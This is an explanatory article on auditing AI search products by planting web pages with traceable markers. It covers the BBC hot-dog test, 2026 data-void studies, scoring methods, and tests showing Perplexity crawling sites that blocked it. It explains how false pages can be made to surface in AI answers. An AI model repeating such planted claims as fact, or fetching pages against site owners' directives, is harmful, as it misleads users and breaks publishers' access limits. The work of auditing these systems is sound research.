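# Auditing AI Search by Planting Web Content: Methods, Errors and Ethics

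## What a planted-content audit is and how AI search produces an answer

In a planted-content audit, the auditor publishes web content and then checks whether an AI system repeats or cites it. These audits test AI search products, which search the web and write an answer from the pages they find, usually with links. Products that can do this include ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its ordinary results. Journalists run such audits to expose weaknesses, marketers to learn what gets a brand mentioned, and academics to measure how these products pick their sources.

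### The hot-dog test

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, ran a small, widely reported planted-content audit. Lily Ray, an expert in search engine optimization (the craft of getting pages to rank well), had told him that companies were steering AI answers just by publishing articles on their own sites. Germain wanted to see whether it was that easy. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says he posted an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic.

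According to Germain's BBC report, partly reprinted in security technologist Bruce Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), the planted article took 20 minutes to write. In it, Germain claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was a popular hobby among technology reporters, and he based his ranking on the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which does not exist. He put himself first, ahead of some invented reporters and some real ones who had given permission. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, his winning total was 7.5 hot dogs.

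Less than 24 hours later the Gemini app and AI Overviews were both giving out the page's claims, nearly word for word, to anyone who asked about hot-dog-eating tech journalists. ChatGPT repeated them too. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, did not. Some of the answers noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added the words "this is not satire" to it, and for a while afterwards the systems seemed to him to take it more seriously. (That is an impression. Nobody reported a count of answers before and after the edit.)

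He published a second page, about the traffic police who were best at hula-hooping. The officers and their careers were made up, and the page named the police departments they supposedly worked for. During the *Scientific American* interview, the host typed the topic into Google, and the AI Overview described a Portland sergeant who directed traffic with hoops and a Miami officer known as "The Spinner".

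### How a page becomes part of an answer

Before a search system can retrieve a page to answer a question, a crawler (a program that downloads web pages automatically) has to find it, either by following a link from a page it already knows or from a list that the site's owner submits. The search company then has to analyze the text and store it in its index, the collection of crawled pages from which its search system retrieves. Google tells site owners that it guarantees neither step. It also groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group, so a page can be crawled and still never appear in search results.

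Google sets two further conditions for its AI features. The page must be eligible for a snippet, the short extract under an ordinary search result. The site's settings in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners, must also include the page in the generative features. The Search Console condition seems to be a recent addition, because an earlier version of Google's guidance, *AI features and your website*, required only that a page be indexed and eligible for a snippet.

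In *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, OpenAI tells site owners to allow its crawler, OAI-Searchbot, if they want to be eligible to appear in ChatGPT's search results. But ChatGPT also sends queries to outside search providers, and OpenAI names Microsoft's Bing as one for the business and university versions. A planted page may therefore reach ChatGPT through another company's index, which an auditor watching only for OpenAI's crawler would miss.

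When a question arrives, the product may not search at all. ChatGPT searches automatically for questions that would benefit from current information, and users can also turn search on manually. Google shows an AI Overview for only some queries. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries from a US location over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. So if an auditor types a few keywords and sees no trace of the planted page, the reason may be only that Google showed no overview.

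If the product does search, it usually writes its own queries instead of using the user's words. OpenAI gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks about the latest drugs that target a protein called CCR8 in cancer. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reviewing the results, for the name of a particular drug and the word "conference". Google calls its version query fan-out, in which the model generates a set of related searches and runs them at the same time. Someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds may set off searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. An auditor who asks one question is therefore in effect asking several written by the model, and the user normally sees only the answer.

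The system then runs those searches against the index and retrieves the matching pages. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* (November 2026) describes this process, and *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the steps. For an AI Overview, Google checks that the top-ranked results are relevant to the query, then passes snippets from them to the model as the basis for the summary. The related searches add pages on other parts of the question.

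Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains that AI Overviews cited appeared nowhere in the first page of ordinary results for the same query. They take this as a sign that Google selects sources for the overviews by a mechanism distinct from its ranking algorithm. They may be right, but fan-out would produce the same pattern without a separate mechanism, since a page can rank well for one of the related searches and badly for the query the user typed. It is hard to tell these explanations apart from outside Google.

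Finally, the model writes the answer from the retrieved material, and the system attaches links to pages meant to support it. Google chooses which links to display, and how, by weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a varied set of sources. Whether a link appears therefore depends partly on page design, and the answer can include claims that the linked pages don't support. Xu and colleagues broke the overviews into 98,020 factual claims and checked each against the pages cited for it. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and a further 7.0% had no counterpart in the source text that the researchers could retrieve.

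### Retrieval is not training

A web page can affect an AI answer by two different routes, which press and blog coverage of Germain's trick has confused. Schneier's headline describes the trick as poisoning AI training data, and Gizmodo likewise wrote that companies scrape the web and feed the results into their models without vetting.

A developer trains a model by running a large collection of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well. The developer then releases the finished model to the public. Whatever the model learned from a page is spread across its parameters, with no link to the source, and stays there until the developer retrains or replaces the model. In retrieval, the system fetches a page while answering and gives the model an extract, without changing the parameters. The extract can affect a later answer only if the system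 supplies it again.

The speed of the hot-dog test points strongly to retrieval, because the developers of several competing products would not all have trained, checked and released new versions that included a reporter's article within a day of its posting. When Gizmodo later asked ChatGPT about the affair, the answer linked to Germain's page. Less than four hours after Schneier's blog post went up, a reader pasted beneath it an answer from the chatbot Grok that already listed his blog among the places that had covered the story. Grok must have just searched the web to include it.

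This reading also helps explain how the answers later changed. Gizmodo found that AI Overviews no longer named Germain and instead reported no prominent tech journalists known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first listed hypothetical champions, then, after more prompting, mentioned Germain's claim and dismissed it as unreal. Gizmodo guessed that the companies had intervened, and they may have. By then, though, a BBC report explaining that the article was false was also online, along with other coverage, and a system that retrieves pages would have found those without any action by Google or OpenAI.

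Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that put her ahead of Germain in a later contest, but the AI answer still named Germain as champion. Germain's explanation was that a BBC article and several blog posts now covered his claim (even though the BBC article called it untrue). He had published into a data void, a topic on which little or no reliable content exists, and had filled it by the time Notopoulos published her article.

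The two routes, training and retrieval, can affect each other. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches*, read 60 ChatGPT conversations and found brand names in the search queries before the system had fetched any pages. This is one practitioner's reading of a small set, and a name might also come from the user's saved memories. Still, training is the most likely origin for most of them, and if so, what a model learned months ago influences which pages it retrieves today. Google's guide for site owners says that its search models use publicly accessible pages both to ground their answers and to learn patterns, so a planted page that stays online long enough could also end up in a later model's training data. An auditor who finds the planted claim in an answer after a day can be confident that it was retrieved, but after a year the claim alone doesn't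 show which route it took.

### What the auditor does

Germain's test was informal, but it had most of the parts that a careful audit has. They come in roughly this order:

1. The auditor writes a page and puts a marker in it, also known as a canary: a distinctive invented name, phrase or number whose later appearance must trace back to that page. A Miami traffic officer known as "The Spinner" for her hula-hooping is a good one.
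2. The auditor publishes the page and waits for crawlers to find it. Before publication comes a baseline check, in which the auditor asks the planned questions and confirms that the marker does not already turn up in the answers.
3. The auditor puts the questions to one or more AI search products and saves the answers.
4. Scoring turns the answers into numbers. The citation rate is the share of answers that link to the planted page. The marker rate is the share whose text contains the marker, with or without a link. Because links and text can come apart, the two rates can differ a good deal.
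5. Inference is the step from those numbers to a claim about the system, such as how often it repeats unsupported statements, or whether it does so more than a rival.
6. Clean-up means taking the page down and checking that the marker has stopped appearing.
7. Disclosure means telling the companies, and anyone else the test affected, what the auditor did.

Germain did contact Google and OpenAI. They replied, by his account, that they knew about the problem and were working on it.

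### Why outsiders plant pages at all

The companies disclose very little about how they choose sources, so auditors cannot rely on asking them. OpenAI says on its help page that ChatGPT's ranking depends on "multiple factors" but does not name them. Google has outlined its steps, but the outline does not cover how it weighs a site's reputation against a close match with the question, or what happens when only one page on a topic exists. Google also does not publish its criteria for when an AI Overview appears.

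Regulators have run into the same problem. The *Publisher CR final decision* from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) lists a lack of transparency about how Google's generative AI uses publishers' content among the problems behind the CMA's new rules for Google ("CR" stands for conduct requirement, a rule on how a particular firm must behave). Under a separate requirement that the CMA (2026) imposed on June 17, Google must rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features, and be open about how it does so. The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) calls for an explanation of how Google selects content for attribution, how it monitors accuracy and how publishers can report mistakes. Google's November document covers much the same topics. It is a real improvement on what was public before, but it is Google's own description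 of its system, and somebody has to check whether the system behaves that way.

One way to check is to send in many ordinary queries and record the results, as Xu and colleagues did. This shows how the system treats the web as it is. But on an ordinary topic, the same fact is on hundreds of pages and probably in the model's training data as well, so nobody can say for certain which page an answer took it from. Planting removes this doubt because if the auditor invented the officer with the hoops and mentioned her on only one page, any description of her in an answer must come from that page, directly or through someone who copied it.

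### What the BBC test could and could not establish

Germain showed that AI search can repeat planted content. An article that took 20 minutes to produce, posted on a little-visited personal site, supplied the substance of answers from Google and OpenAI within a day. One clear case is enough to show that this can happen, and the hula-hooping page, which worked when someone other than Germain ran the search, strengthens the evidence. The case also shows a weakness in Google's description of AI Overviews as surfacing information "backed up by top web results". The hot-dog answers were backed up in the sense that they closely matched their source, but the source was false.

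One or two successes don't show whether a system repeats such pages nearly always or only now and then. In the interview, Germain mentioned a study which found that when people ask for the best product of some kind, ChatGPT cites a company's self-promoting list in about 44 percent of cases. That figure can't be applied to invented contests, because it concerns companies ranking real products, including their own.

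The test also doesn't show who would have seen the false answer. Gizmodo noted that Google's search data for the topic was a flat line, so hardly anyone was asking about it before the story came out. ChatGPT can use a person's location and saved memories when it rewrites a question, so it might have run different searches for two people who asked the same thing.

Germain also had nothing to compare his result with. He says search specialists told him that the tricks now working on AI tools would not have fooled older search engines. That may well be right for competitive subjects like loans or lawyers, but an ordinary Google search for hot-dog-eating journalists would presumably also have put his article at or near the top, because there was nothing else to show. His better argument is that a list of links lets readers see whose website a claim comes from and discount it accordingly, but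 testing that would require studying readers as well as answers. The contrast with Claude is also hard to interpret. In Gizmodo's view, Claude was either more discerning or slower to pick up the page, but it may also not have searched at all, or may have searched an index that did not yet hold the page. Germain would have needed to publish a second new page, with a true claim, on the same day to tell whether Claude had used good judgment or simply lacked the page.

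## Building the planted page and deciding what counts as a hit

Germain could trace the hula-hooping officer in Google's answer to his own page because he had made her up. A more careful auditor chooses the subject, markers and baseline questions before publishing anything, so that answers can be traced to the planted page.

### Making an answer traceable

Inventing a subject isn't enough to show that a language model retrieved the planted page, because the model can guess. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) planted a page about "dual-proof login", a phrase they had coined for two-factor authentication. A model could work out from the name alone that logging in takes two proofs, so an answer with that explanation doesn't show that it retrieved the page. Before launching their pages, the researchers asked ChatGPT about 23 of their topics. It answered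 that 17 of them did not exist. It connected the other six to something real, and three of those six answers also contained unsupported claims.

The auditor adds details to the page that nobody would guess. Guerra and colleagues gave each topic three to five of these markers. Their page claiming that small aircraft are always red had a "Prof. Benji Nato", an "AeroColor Safety Study 2025" and the phrase "spectral contrast gain in humid haze". The professor's name is the best of the three because a model that mentions him will probably get it right, but it may reword the phrase about haze into something that any article on aircraft paint could contain.

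*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used both strong and weak markers. One planted subject was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", supposedly a way to reduce cavitation (bubbles forming in a liquid) in spacecraft fuel tanks. Its markers included the number of an invented white paper, SOFDI-WP-2026-0371, which no other page will contain by chance. But the markers for an article on whether AI will replace junior programmers included "junior developers", a phrase almost any answer to that question would use. The researchers also gave two subjects, a windmill theme park and a photography project, the same pair of figures (2,874 participants and 41,680 images), so the figures alone can't show which page an answer came from.

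A marker should also be a term that doesn't appear in the question. "Cactus Gravity Protocol" was on the list of markers, although almost any answer to a question about the protocol would use the name. The coders must have discounted it, because Perplexity linked to the planted articles in 13 of 35 answers about the protocol, yet they recorded no markers for it. Guerra and colleagues state explicitly that a term does not count if it appears only because the user typed it.

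### Putting a number on the baseline

Liu and colleagues, who work at Fudan University in Shanghai, turned the baseline check into a measure called prior knowledge density, or PKD. For a topic *t* and *N* AI search systems,

PKD(*t*) = (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*ₙ) / *N*

where each *S* is 1 if that system gives a substantive answer about the topic before publication, and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is substantive if it contains at least one factual claim specific to the topic. Two of the researchers labeled the answers independently, and when they couldn't agree they counted the answer as substantive, which makes the check harder to pass. A topic had to score below 0.05.

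With ten systems, the measure can only be a multiple of 0.1, so a single substantive answer puts a topic over the 0.05 limit. The threshold therefore requires zero substantive answers, and would allow one only with at least 21 systems (1/21 is about 0.048). For a later test, the researchers reported a density below 0.01 across ten AI systems and three ordinary search engines, which also means zero. It would be simpler to report that none of the systems produced a specific claim about the topic.

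A real subject, such as the future of junior programmers, already appears on the web. For such subjects, Liu and colleagues apply the same formula to the markers, and *S* is 1 if a system's answer contains any of them. Taken literally, this rule would have failed the programmer topic just because an answer contained "junior developers". The topic passed, so the coders presumably ignored that phrase here too.

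The density counts systems, regardless of how often the auditor asked each one. If a system produces a matching claim in one answer out of five, an auditor who asks only one baseline question will miss it four times out of five. The auditor should ask the planned questions several times and never include the marker in them.

### Two studies from October 2026

The two strongest planted-content audits so far came out in October 2026. The Abu Dhabi team planted one page on each of many topics, while the Fudan team spread a few topics across many publishing platforms.

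Guerra and colleagues began with 90 draft topics, each a line or two describing a made-up claim. Two of them wrote the drafts, and the others checked whether each topic was harmless, whether it fit its category and whether ChatGPT could find anything about it. They dropped "hysteria" as an example of an outdated term because people still use it. They also dropped an invented aircraft that outperformed its competitors, since it might have come up in searches about real aircraft. After a round of votes and three hour-long meetings, 56 topics were left, covering five kinds of data void:

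- Breaking news: an invented detail attached to a recent event, such as the red aircraft, which the researchers tied to the 2026 Singapore Airshow.
- New terms: "algorithmic sanctuary zones", meaning places where sensors and tracking are switched off.
- Outdated terms: "heart balm actions", once lawsuits over emotional harm, which the page reinterpreted as emotional-security claims for pregnant women.
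- Fragmented concepts: a familiar idea under an unfamiliar name, like dual-proof login.
- Problematic queries: loaded questions that presuppose a conspiracy, for instance that governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside.

The researchers had ChatGPT write one page per topic, checked every page by hand and published them. Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro three versions of a question about each topic (neutral, excited and skeptical). The planted page turned up in some form in 156 of the 504 answers (56 topics × 3 versions × 3 systems), or 31%. That figure depends on the mix of hosting sites the researchers used, because the 15 pages on the least visible sites never appeared. It also applies only to data voids, because the researchers had kept topics on which ChatGPT found little or nothing.

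Liu and colleagues wrote about three subjects: the Cactus Gravity Protocol, the future of junior programmers and an invented ergonomic keyboard. They published one article per subject on each of nine platforms, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, for 27 articles in all. Then they questioned ten AI search systems, six of them Chinese, every day for a week and collected 1,004 answers. The citation rate was 17.5% (176 answers linked to a planted article), and the marker rate was 7.5% (75 answers contained a marker). Both rates include answers from the days before a system had picked up any of the articles.

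The studies used different systems, topics and waiting times, and counted different things as a hit, so we can't conclude from 31% and 17.5% that the Abu Dhabi pages did nearly twice as well.

### A gap in the Abu Dhabi baseline

Guerra and colleagues tested three systems but ran their baseline only on ChatGPT. They used it to decide whether a topic was a data void and to check 23 topics just before launch. They report a success rate of 0% before publication because no answer could cite, use or list a page that did not yet exist. For links, this is true by definition. But a model can produce a matching claim without any page, and they did not check for this on Gemini or Sonar Pro.

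The missing baselines for two of the systems matter little here. Of the 156 hits, 151 included a link to the planted page, which can't be a coincidence. The other five were identified by markers alone, and all came from Gemini, one of the two systems without a baseline. If all five were coincidences, the overall rate would fall from 31% to 30%. The same omission could undermine the whole result of a study that counted mostly markers.

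### Cited, used, listed or absent

Guerra and colleagues define four outcomes according to whether an answer contains the planted content, a link to the page, or both:

- Cited: the content and a link to its source both appear (144 answers).
- Used: the content appears, perhaps paraphrased, without a link (5 answers).
- Listed: a link appears among the sources, but the content doesn't appear in the text (7 answers).
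- Absent: neither appears (348 answers).

Their 31% combines the first three categories. The citation rate here counts only the cited and listed answers, which were 151 of 504. Their results don't give a marker rate, because the researchers searched for markers only in answers that had no link. They coded the other answers as cited if the link was in the body.

Liu and colleagues measured both rates on all their answers and found that they differed widely. At least 101 of the 176 answers that linked to a planted article contained none of its markers, even if every answer with a marker also had a link. The gap varied a lot by subject. The first three rows below count only answers from the day a system first cited the planted material onward, so their rates are higher than those for the full week. The last row covers the whole week of a follow-up with ten more invented subjects.

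| Subject | Answers | Citation rate | Marker rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cactus Gravity Protocol | 205 | 63% | 32% |
| Future of junior programmers | 85 | 19% | 4% |
| Invented keyboard | 85 | 36% | 5% |
| Ten further subjects | 2,100 | 32% | 29% |

A link can appear without a marker if the system used the page for a general description and left out the odd statistics, or if it added the link to support a sentence drawn mainly from another source. When asked about the keyboard, the Chinese system Qwen linked to a planted article in 20 of 35 answers, but only one of the 35 contained a marker. A marker can also appear without a link if the product shows few of its sources, or if the system read a copy of the page at another address.

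The choice of markers also matters. A short answer about a keyboard need not mention the number of a benchmark report, even if the system relied on the article completely. In the follow-up, where the two rates nearly match, the markers for a late-night soy milk stall included its price and opening hours, which someone asking about a stall would want to know. I suspect this explains much of the difference between the keyboard and the stall, though the subjects differed in other ways too. A low marker rate can mean that the system was cautious with the page's claims, or that the auditor picked details that any sensible summary would omit. Planting both details that a summary would normally include and details it would normally omit on each page, and reporting them separately, would help distinguish these explanations.

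### When the answer comes with a warning

Guerra and colleagues count an AI answer as a success for the planted page if it describes the red aircraft and links to the page, even if it adds that no other source supports the claim. They later reviewed the 149 answers that cited and used the page and found that 40 (26.8%) carried a warning. They defined a warning broadly, as any hedge near the citation, from "unverified" to a remark that the source was not official.

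Whether such an answer is a failure depends on what the auditor set out to learn. It shows beyond doubt that the system retrieved the page, but if the auditor is testing whether the system misleads people, it looks more like a pass. When the only source on a subject is one obscure page, telling the user about it and saying that nothing else supports it is close to the best answer available, and arguably more helpful than pretending to have found nothing. A scoring rule that treats this the same as repeating the claim without a caveat penalizes behavior the auditor would presumably like to see. Still, a hedge isn't a full remedy, because a reader in a hurry may remember the red aircraft and forget the caveat, and Guerra and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that generic warnings protect people only weakly.

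If only repetition without a warning counts as a hit, the Abu Dhabi rate drops from 31% to about 22% (109 of 504). The comparison between products also changes. When every kind of hit counts, the three systems are close together, with Gemini at 33% and ChatGPT and Sonar Pro at 30% each. When only repetition without a warning counts, Gemini is at 27%, Sonar Pro at 20% and ChatGPT at 18%. This gap is consistent with the researchers' statistical model, in which Gemini's odds of adding a warning are about half the average. A newspaper could accurately report either that the three products did about equally badly or that Gemini was clearly worse.

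Some answers reject the claim outright, as ChatGPT eventually did with Germain's hot-dog title. An answer that links to a planted page while calling its claim false would still raise the citation rate. It is safer to record separately whether an answer asserts, hedges or rejects the claim, and to decide before seeing any answers which of these will count as a failure.

### Who reads the answers

A script can find links reliably once it has followed any redirects to the final address. Identifying markers takes more judgment because models paraphrase. Liu and colleagues first searched for exact phrases and numbers, and then two of them independently reviewed possible paraphrases. When the two couldn't agree, they recorded no marker. Their rule for the baseline was also strict, so doubtful cases counted against finding an effect both before and after publication.

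Guerra and colleagues used ChatGPT for the first reading of the answers. For each marker, they gave it the user's question, the relevant passage from the planted page and the answer, and asked whether the answer contained the marker's content. To choose the model, they had read 38 answers themselves and found planted content without a link in three. ChatGPT caught all three, with two false positives. Sonar Pro and Claude each caught two, with three false positives.

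Two false alarms for three real cases would have inflated the count badly, so a member of the team checked every answer that ChatGPT marked as positive. This check removes false alarms but can't find missed cases, because nobody rereads the answers marked as negative. Catching three out of three is weak evidence that the model misses few, since a judge that catches only half of such cases would still get all three one time in eight. In this study the uncertainty affects a small category, because nearly all the hits had links. An auditor who relies mainly on markers should also have people read a random sample of the answers that the model scored as negative.

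Using ChatGPT to grade a test that includes ChatGPT is also a little awkward. Comparing judges was a reasonable precaution, and because of the human check, any favoritism toward its own answers could affect only the cases it failed to report. ChatGPT also made the first classification of warnings, where a hedge can be faint, and one researcher validated it. Having a second person classify the answers independently would show how much the 26.8% depends on one person's judgment of what counts as a hedge.

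### Did the system take in the page, or accept the claim?

Auditors can use planted pages to find out whether a system took in a particular piece of content, and by what route, or to find out whether it will present a false claim as fact. For the first purpose, the marker doesn't have to mean anything, and some of the best-known tests of this kind involved no false story.

In 2010 Google suspected that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was copying its results. According to Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results*, Google made up about 100 search terms, such as "hiybbprqag", after checking that they returned nothing, or a few poor matches, on either engine. It then forced an unrelated page to the top of its own results for each term. About 20 engineers searched for the terms at home, using Microsoft's browser and toolbar, and clicked on the top result. They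 began on December 17, and by December 31 some of the same pages were appearing on Bing for the same terms. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Hiybbprqag?*, Google compared the inserted results to marked bills in a bank, since the pages did not contain the terms and there was no reason for a search engine to return them.

Only seven to nine of the 100 terms produced hits. That is weak evidence of how much Bing depended on Google, but it is enough to show that information passed from Google to Bing. The hits fit both companies' descriptions of what happened. Google called it copying. Microsoft replied that it learned from the clicks of people who had opted in to sharing them, one signal among many, and that Google's experiment "seems like a hack to confuse and manipulate some of these signals".

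Cloudflare, which handles and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, ran a similar test on Perplexity in 2025 after customers complained that it was reading pages from which they had blocked its crawlers. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, describes how they bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, told all crawlers to stay out and asked Perplexity about the sites. Its answers contained detailed information about what was on them. When the researchers blocked Perplexity's hidden crawler, its answers became vaguer and lost the details of the original pages. When they ran the test on ChatGPT, its crawler read the instruction and stopped.

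These comparisons make the test much more convincing than if it had shown only that Perplexity knew about the sites. The questions named the domains, so the test can show whether Perplexity fetches a page on request, but not whether it would have found the sites through its own index. Perplexity disputed Cloudflare's account.

Reddit (2025) also used the marked-bills comparison, in its complaint against Perplexity and three data-scraping companies. Reddit says it created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity was giving out its contents within hours, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Copyrighted Posts*. Reddit concludes that Perplexity or the other companies must have scraped the post from Google's results. The marker can show that the text came from the test post, but not which company scraped it. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed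 With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reports that a judge has allowed the claims against Perplexity and one of the scraping companies to go ahead, but that ruling does not decide whether the test happened as Reddit describes it.

None of these tests can show whether a system will present an unsupported claim as fact. If a page contains only a nonsense word or an unusual but true fact, repeating it is not an error. To test for that error, the auditor has to publish an unsupported claim.

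### How false the page needs to be

An auditor should publish no more false content than the test requires. A test of intake can use none. For example, someone who names a houseplant Quorbin Eight and posts the fact online has published a unique, traceable and true statement. A test of whether a system repeats unsupported claims does need a falsehood, but it can be about something that doesn't exist, like the Cactus Gravity Protocol, so nobody is going to base a decision on it. Only a test of whether a planted page can displace true information about a real subject needs false statements about that subject.

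In one experiment, Liu and colleagues used potentially harmful details about real places when harmless ones would have worked equally well. They were testing whether AI systems pick up an article sooner if it appears on a publishing platform they often cite. They wrote pairs of articles about five real travel destinations, with conflicting details to tell the two articles in each pair apart. The details included coastal pollution above a health threshold and manganese dust in the air. The researchers used these details only for tracing and withheld the names of the places from their paper, but they already had harmless details they could have used, such as a Soviet-style reindeer set meal.

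Results from small falsehoods may not carry over to claims people care about, which is the main objection to using them. A system might repeat a claim about cactus gravity because nothing on the web contradicts it, but handle a false claim about a vaccine differently. The Fudan results partly support this objection, as the planted articles influenced answers about junior programmers, a widely discussed subject, far less than answers about the invented protocol. Guerra and colleagues also acknowledge the problem, and note that planting disinformation on a well-covered subject such as vaccine efficacy would raise further ethical concerns. An auditor who has tested only invented subjects should therefore claim only that the system repeats planted claims about invented subjects, and should not publish a more harmful page just to support a broader claim.

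## Publication, indexing and removal as sources of error

An auditor who writes a harmless page with excellent markers and asks sensible questions still learns nothing about an AI system if the page never reaches it. The score depends on both how the page reaches the system and what the system does with it, but auditors usually want to measure only the second.

### Three stages in one score

For a system that retrieves pages from an index, the chance that a marker appears in an answer is a product of three chances:

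P(marker appears) = P(indexed) × P(retrieved | indexed) × P(used | retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first factor is the chance that the page is in the index the system searches. The second is the chance that the system retrieves an indexed page for a question, and the third is the chance that it puts a retrieved page's content into the answer. Only the third factor describes how the system treats an unsupported claim.

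Suppose an auditor plants a set of pages, asks two systems about them, and scores each system by how often it repeats the planted claims (the numbers here are invented). System A's index holds 90% of the pages. A retrieves an indexed page for half of the questions and repeats its claim 60% of the time, so its score is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27. System B's index holds only 30% of the pages, but B retrieves those for 90% of the questions and repeats the claim every time, so its score is 0.3 × 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.27. The scores are equal, although B is much more likely to repeat a claim it retrieves. If B's developer improved its crawler until the index held 90% of the pages, B's score would triple to 0.81 with no change in how B handles claims.

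Comparing results across pages can help to tell two such systems apart. On a given day a page is either in the index or not, and that affects every question about it. With A, nine in ten pages would turn up, each in about 30% of the answers to questions about it. With B, only three in ten would turn up, but each in about 90% of those answers. An auditor who plants one page and asks a hundred questions can't see this pattern, because all hundred answers depend on whether that one page is indexed.

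### What an auditor can observe at each stage

Search Console shows whether Google has indexed a page. Guerra and colleagues in Abu Dhabi used it for 41 of their 56 pages, and Google had indexed all 41 within 48 hours. This is good evidence that the pages were indexed for Gemini, which searches Google. It is only weak evidence for ChatGPT, because the researchers couldn't determine whose index ChatGPT was using, although the pages it retrieved overlapped somewhat with Google's results for the same words.

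A server log, the record of requests to a website, shows which crawlers have downloaded a page and when. Crawlers associated with AI products reached the Abu Dhabi team's oldest domain ten days after launch, more than a week after Google had indexed the pages there. A visit in the log doesn't prove that the company kept the page in its index. The absence of a visit is even weaker evidence that the product can't find the page, because the product may rely on another company's index or send a crawler that doesn't identify itself, as Cloudflare found Perplexity doing. The auditor also needs a host that provides logs. The researchers couldn't track crawlers on their other 36 pages, which were on GitHub Pages, a free hosting service.

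The sources listed under an answer are usually a small part of what the system retrieved. ChatGPT's web version keeps an undocumented record of each conversation, including the searches it ran, the addresses it retrieved and the ones it cited. Guerra and colleagues wrote a browser extension to save these records while ChatGPT answered questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require web search. ChatGPT cited 229 of the retrieved pages they analyzed and left 9,358 uncited, a citation rate of about one in 42. A missing link is therefore very weak evidence that a system never retrieved the page. An address in the record may also never have been opened, because ChatGPT opens only a few of the addresses its searches return.

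With such records, an auditor could divide the planted pages ChatGPT missed into those it never retrieved and those it retrieved but left out. Guerra and colleagues report this breakdown for the benchmark questions but not for their planted pages. They found no equivalent record for Gemini or Perplexity. OpenAI told them that it exposes the searches, addresses and citations intentionally, because its web page needs them for display, but an auditor can't count on OpenAI continuing to expose them.

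Sometimes the answers show where the process broke down. In the Fudan team's follow-up with ten invented subjects, Liu and colleagues published three posts on each subject, always on the same three platforms. Nine subjects produced at least one citation or marker. The tenth, an aroma storage box called the Muxi Yige, produced none in 210 answers. Someone who saw only that score would have concluded that ten AI systems had rejected a false claim. But when the researchers read the answers, they found signs that the systems had misread the name or rewritten it as something else, and so had looked for the wrong thing.

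### The host can reverse the ranking

Guerra and colleagues put 20 of their pages on a domain more than six years old, which had links from other sites, pages already in Google's index and an existing connection to Search Console. They put the other 36 on new GitHub Pages sites, and submitted 21 of these to Google by hand, leaving 15 unsubmitted. Hosting had a stronger effect than anything else the researchers varied, including the kind of data void and the tone of the question. The table shows how many answers contained or linked to a planted page on day 25.

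| System | Established domain | New sites, submitted | New sites, not submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 47 of 60 (78%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 0 of 45 |
| ChatGPT | 23 of 60 (38%) | 27 of 63 (43%) | 0 of 45 |
| Sonar Pro | 31 of 60 (52%) | 19 of 63 (30%) | 0 of 45 |

Quite possibly, no index ever held the 15 pages behind the zeros in the last column. Nobody notified Google of them, and GitHub supplied no logs. The zeros are therefore not evidence that the AI search tools showed good judgment.

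Gemini's rate was twice ChatGPT's on the established domain, but ChatGPT's was three times Gemini's on the new submitted sites. These differences nearly cancel over all 56 topics, so the three systems' overall rates were within four points of each other. The researchers' test for a difference between the systems gave a p-value of 0.35, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about a third of the time if the systems were alike. They concluded that users could not reliably protect themselves by switching products.

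The test could hardly have found anything else, because the researchers' statistical model gives each system one adjustment that applies equally to every kind of site. Without an interaction term, which would let a system do better on one kind of site and worse on another, the model averages out the reversal. The remaining difference between systems depends on how the researchers happened to divide their pages between the established domain and new sites. If the rates had held, putting all 41 submitted pages on the established domain would have shown Gemini repeating planted content twice as often as ChatGPT, while putting them all on new sites would have shown ChatGPT repeating it three times as often as Gemini.

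They did not test the reversal itself, and it rests on about 20 pages per column because each page supplied three answers per system. But the gaps are wide and run in opposite directions, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. An auditor who finds such a pattern should report each system's rate separately for each kind of site.

Google had indexed both groups of pages within two days, so the first stage, indexing, probably didn't cause Gemini's drop from 78% to 14%. More likely, Google ranked the pages on new sites too low for Gemini to retrieve them. Gemini might then treat a false claim on a new site the same way as those on the old domain if the page ranked well. Gemini may also have given less weight to pages at unfamiliar addresses, and these two explanations can't be separated without a record of what it retrieved.

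The team acknowledges that its hosting levels combine several factors. The established domain differed from the new sites in age, host, incoming links and connection to Search Console, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The two groups of new sites make a cleaner comparison because they shared a host and differed mainly in whether anyone submitted the pages. But each group also had its own topics, and results varied widely by topic. On the established domain, a page claiming that green jackets at a New Delhi summit were coordinated political branding appeared in all nine answers about it, while a page about the return of infrared phone transfer appeared in none.

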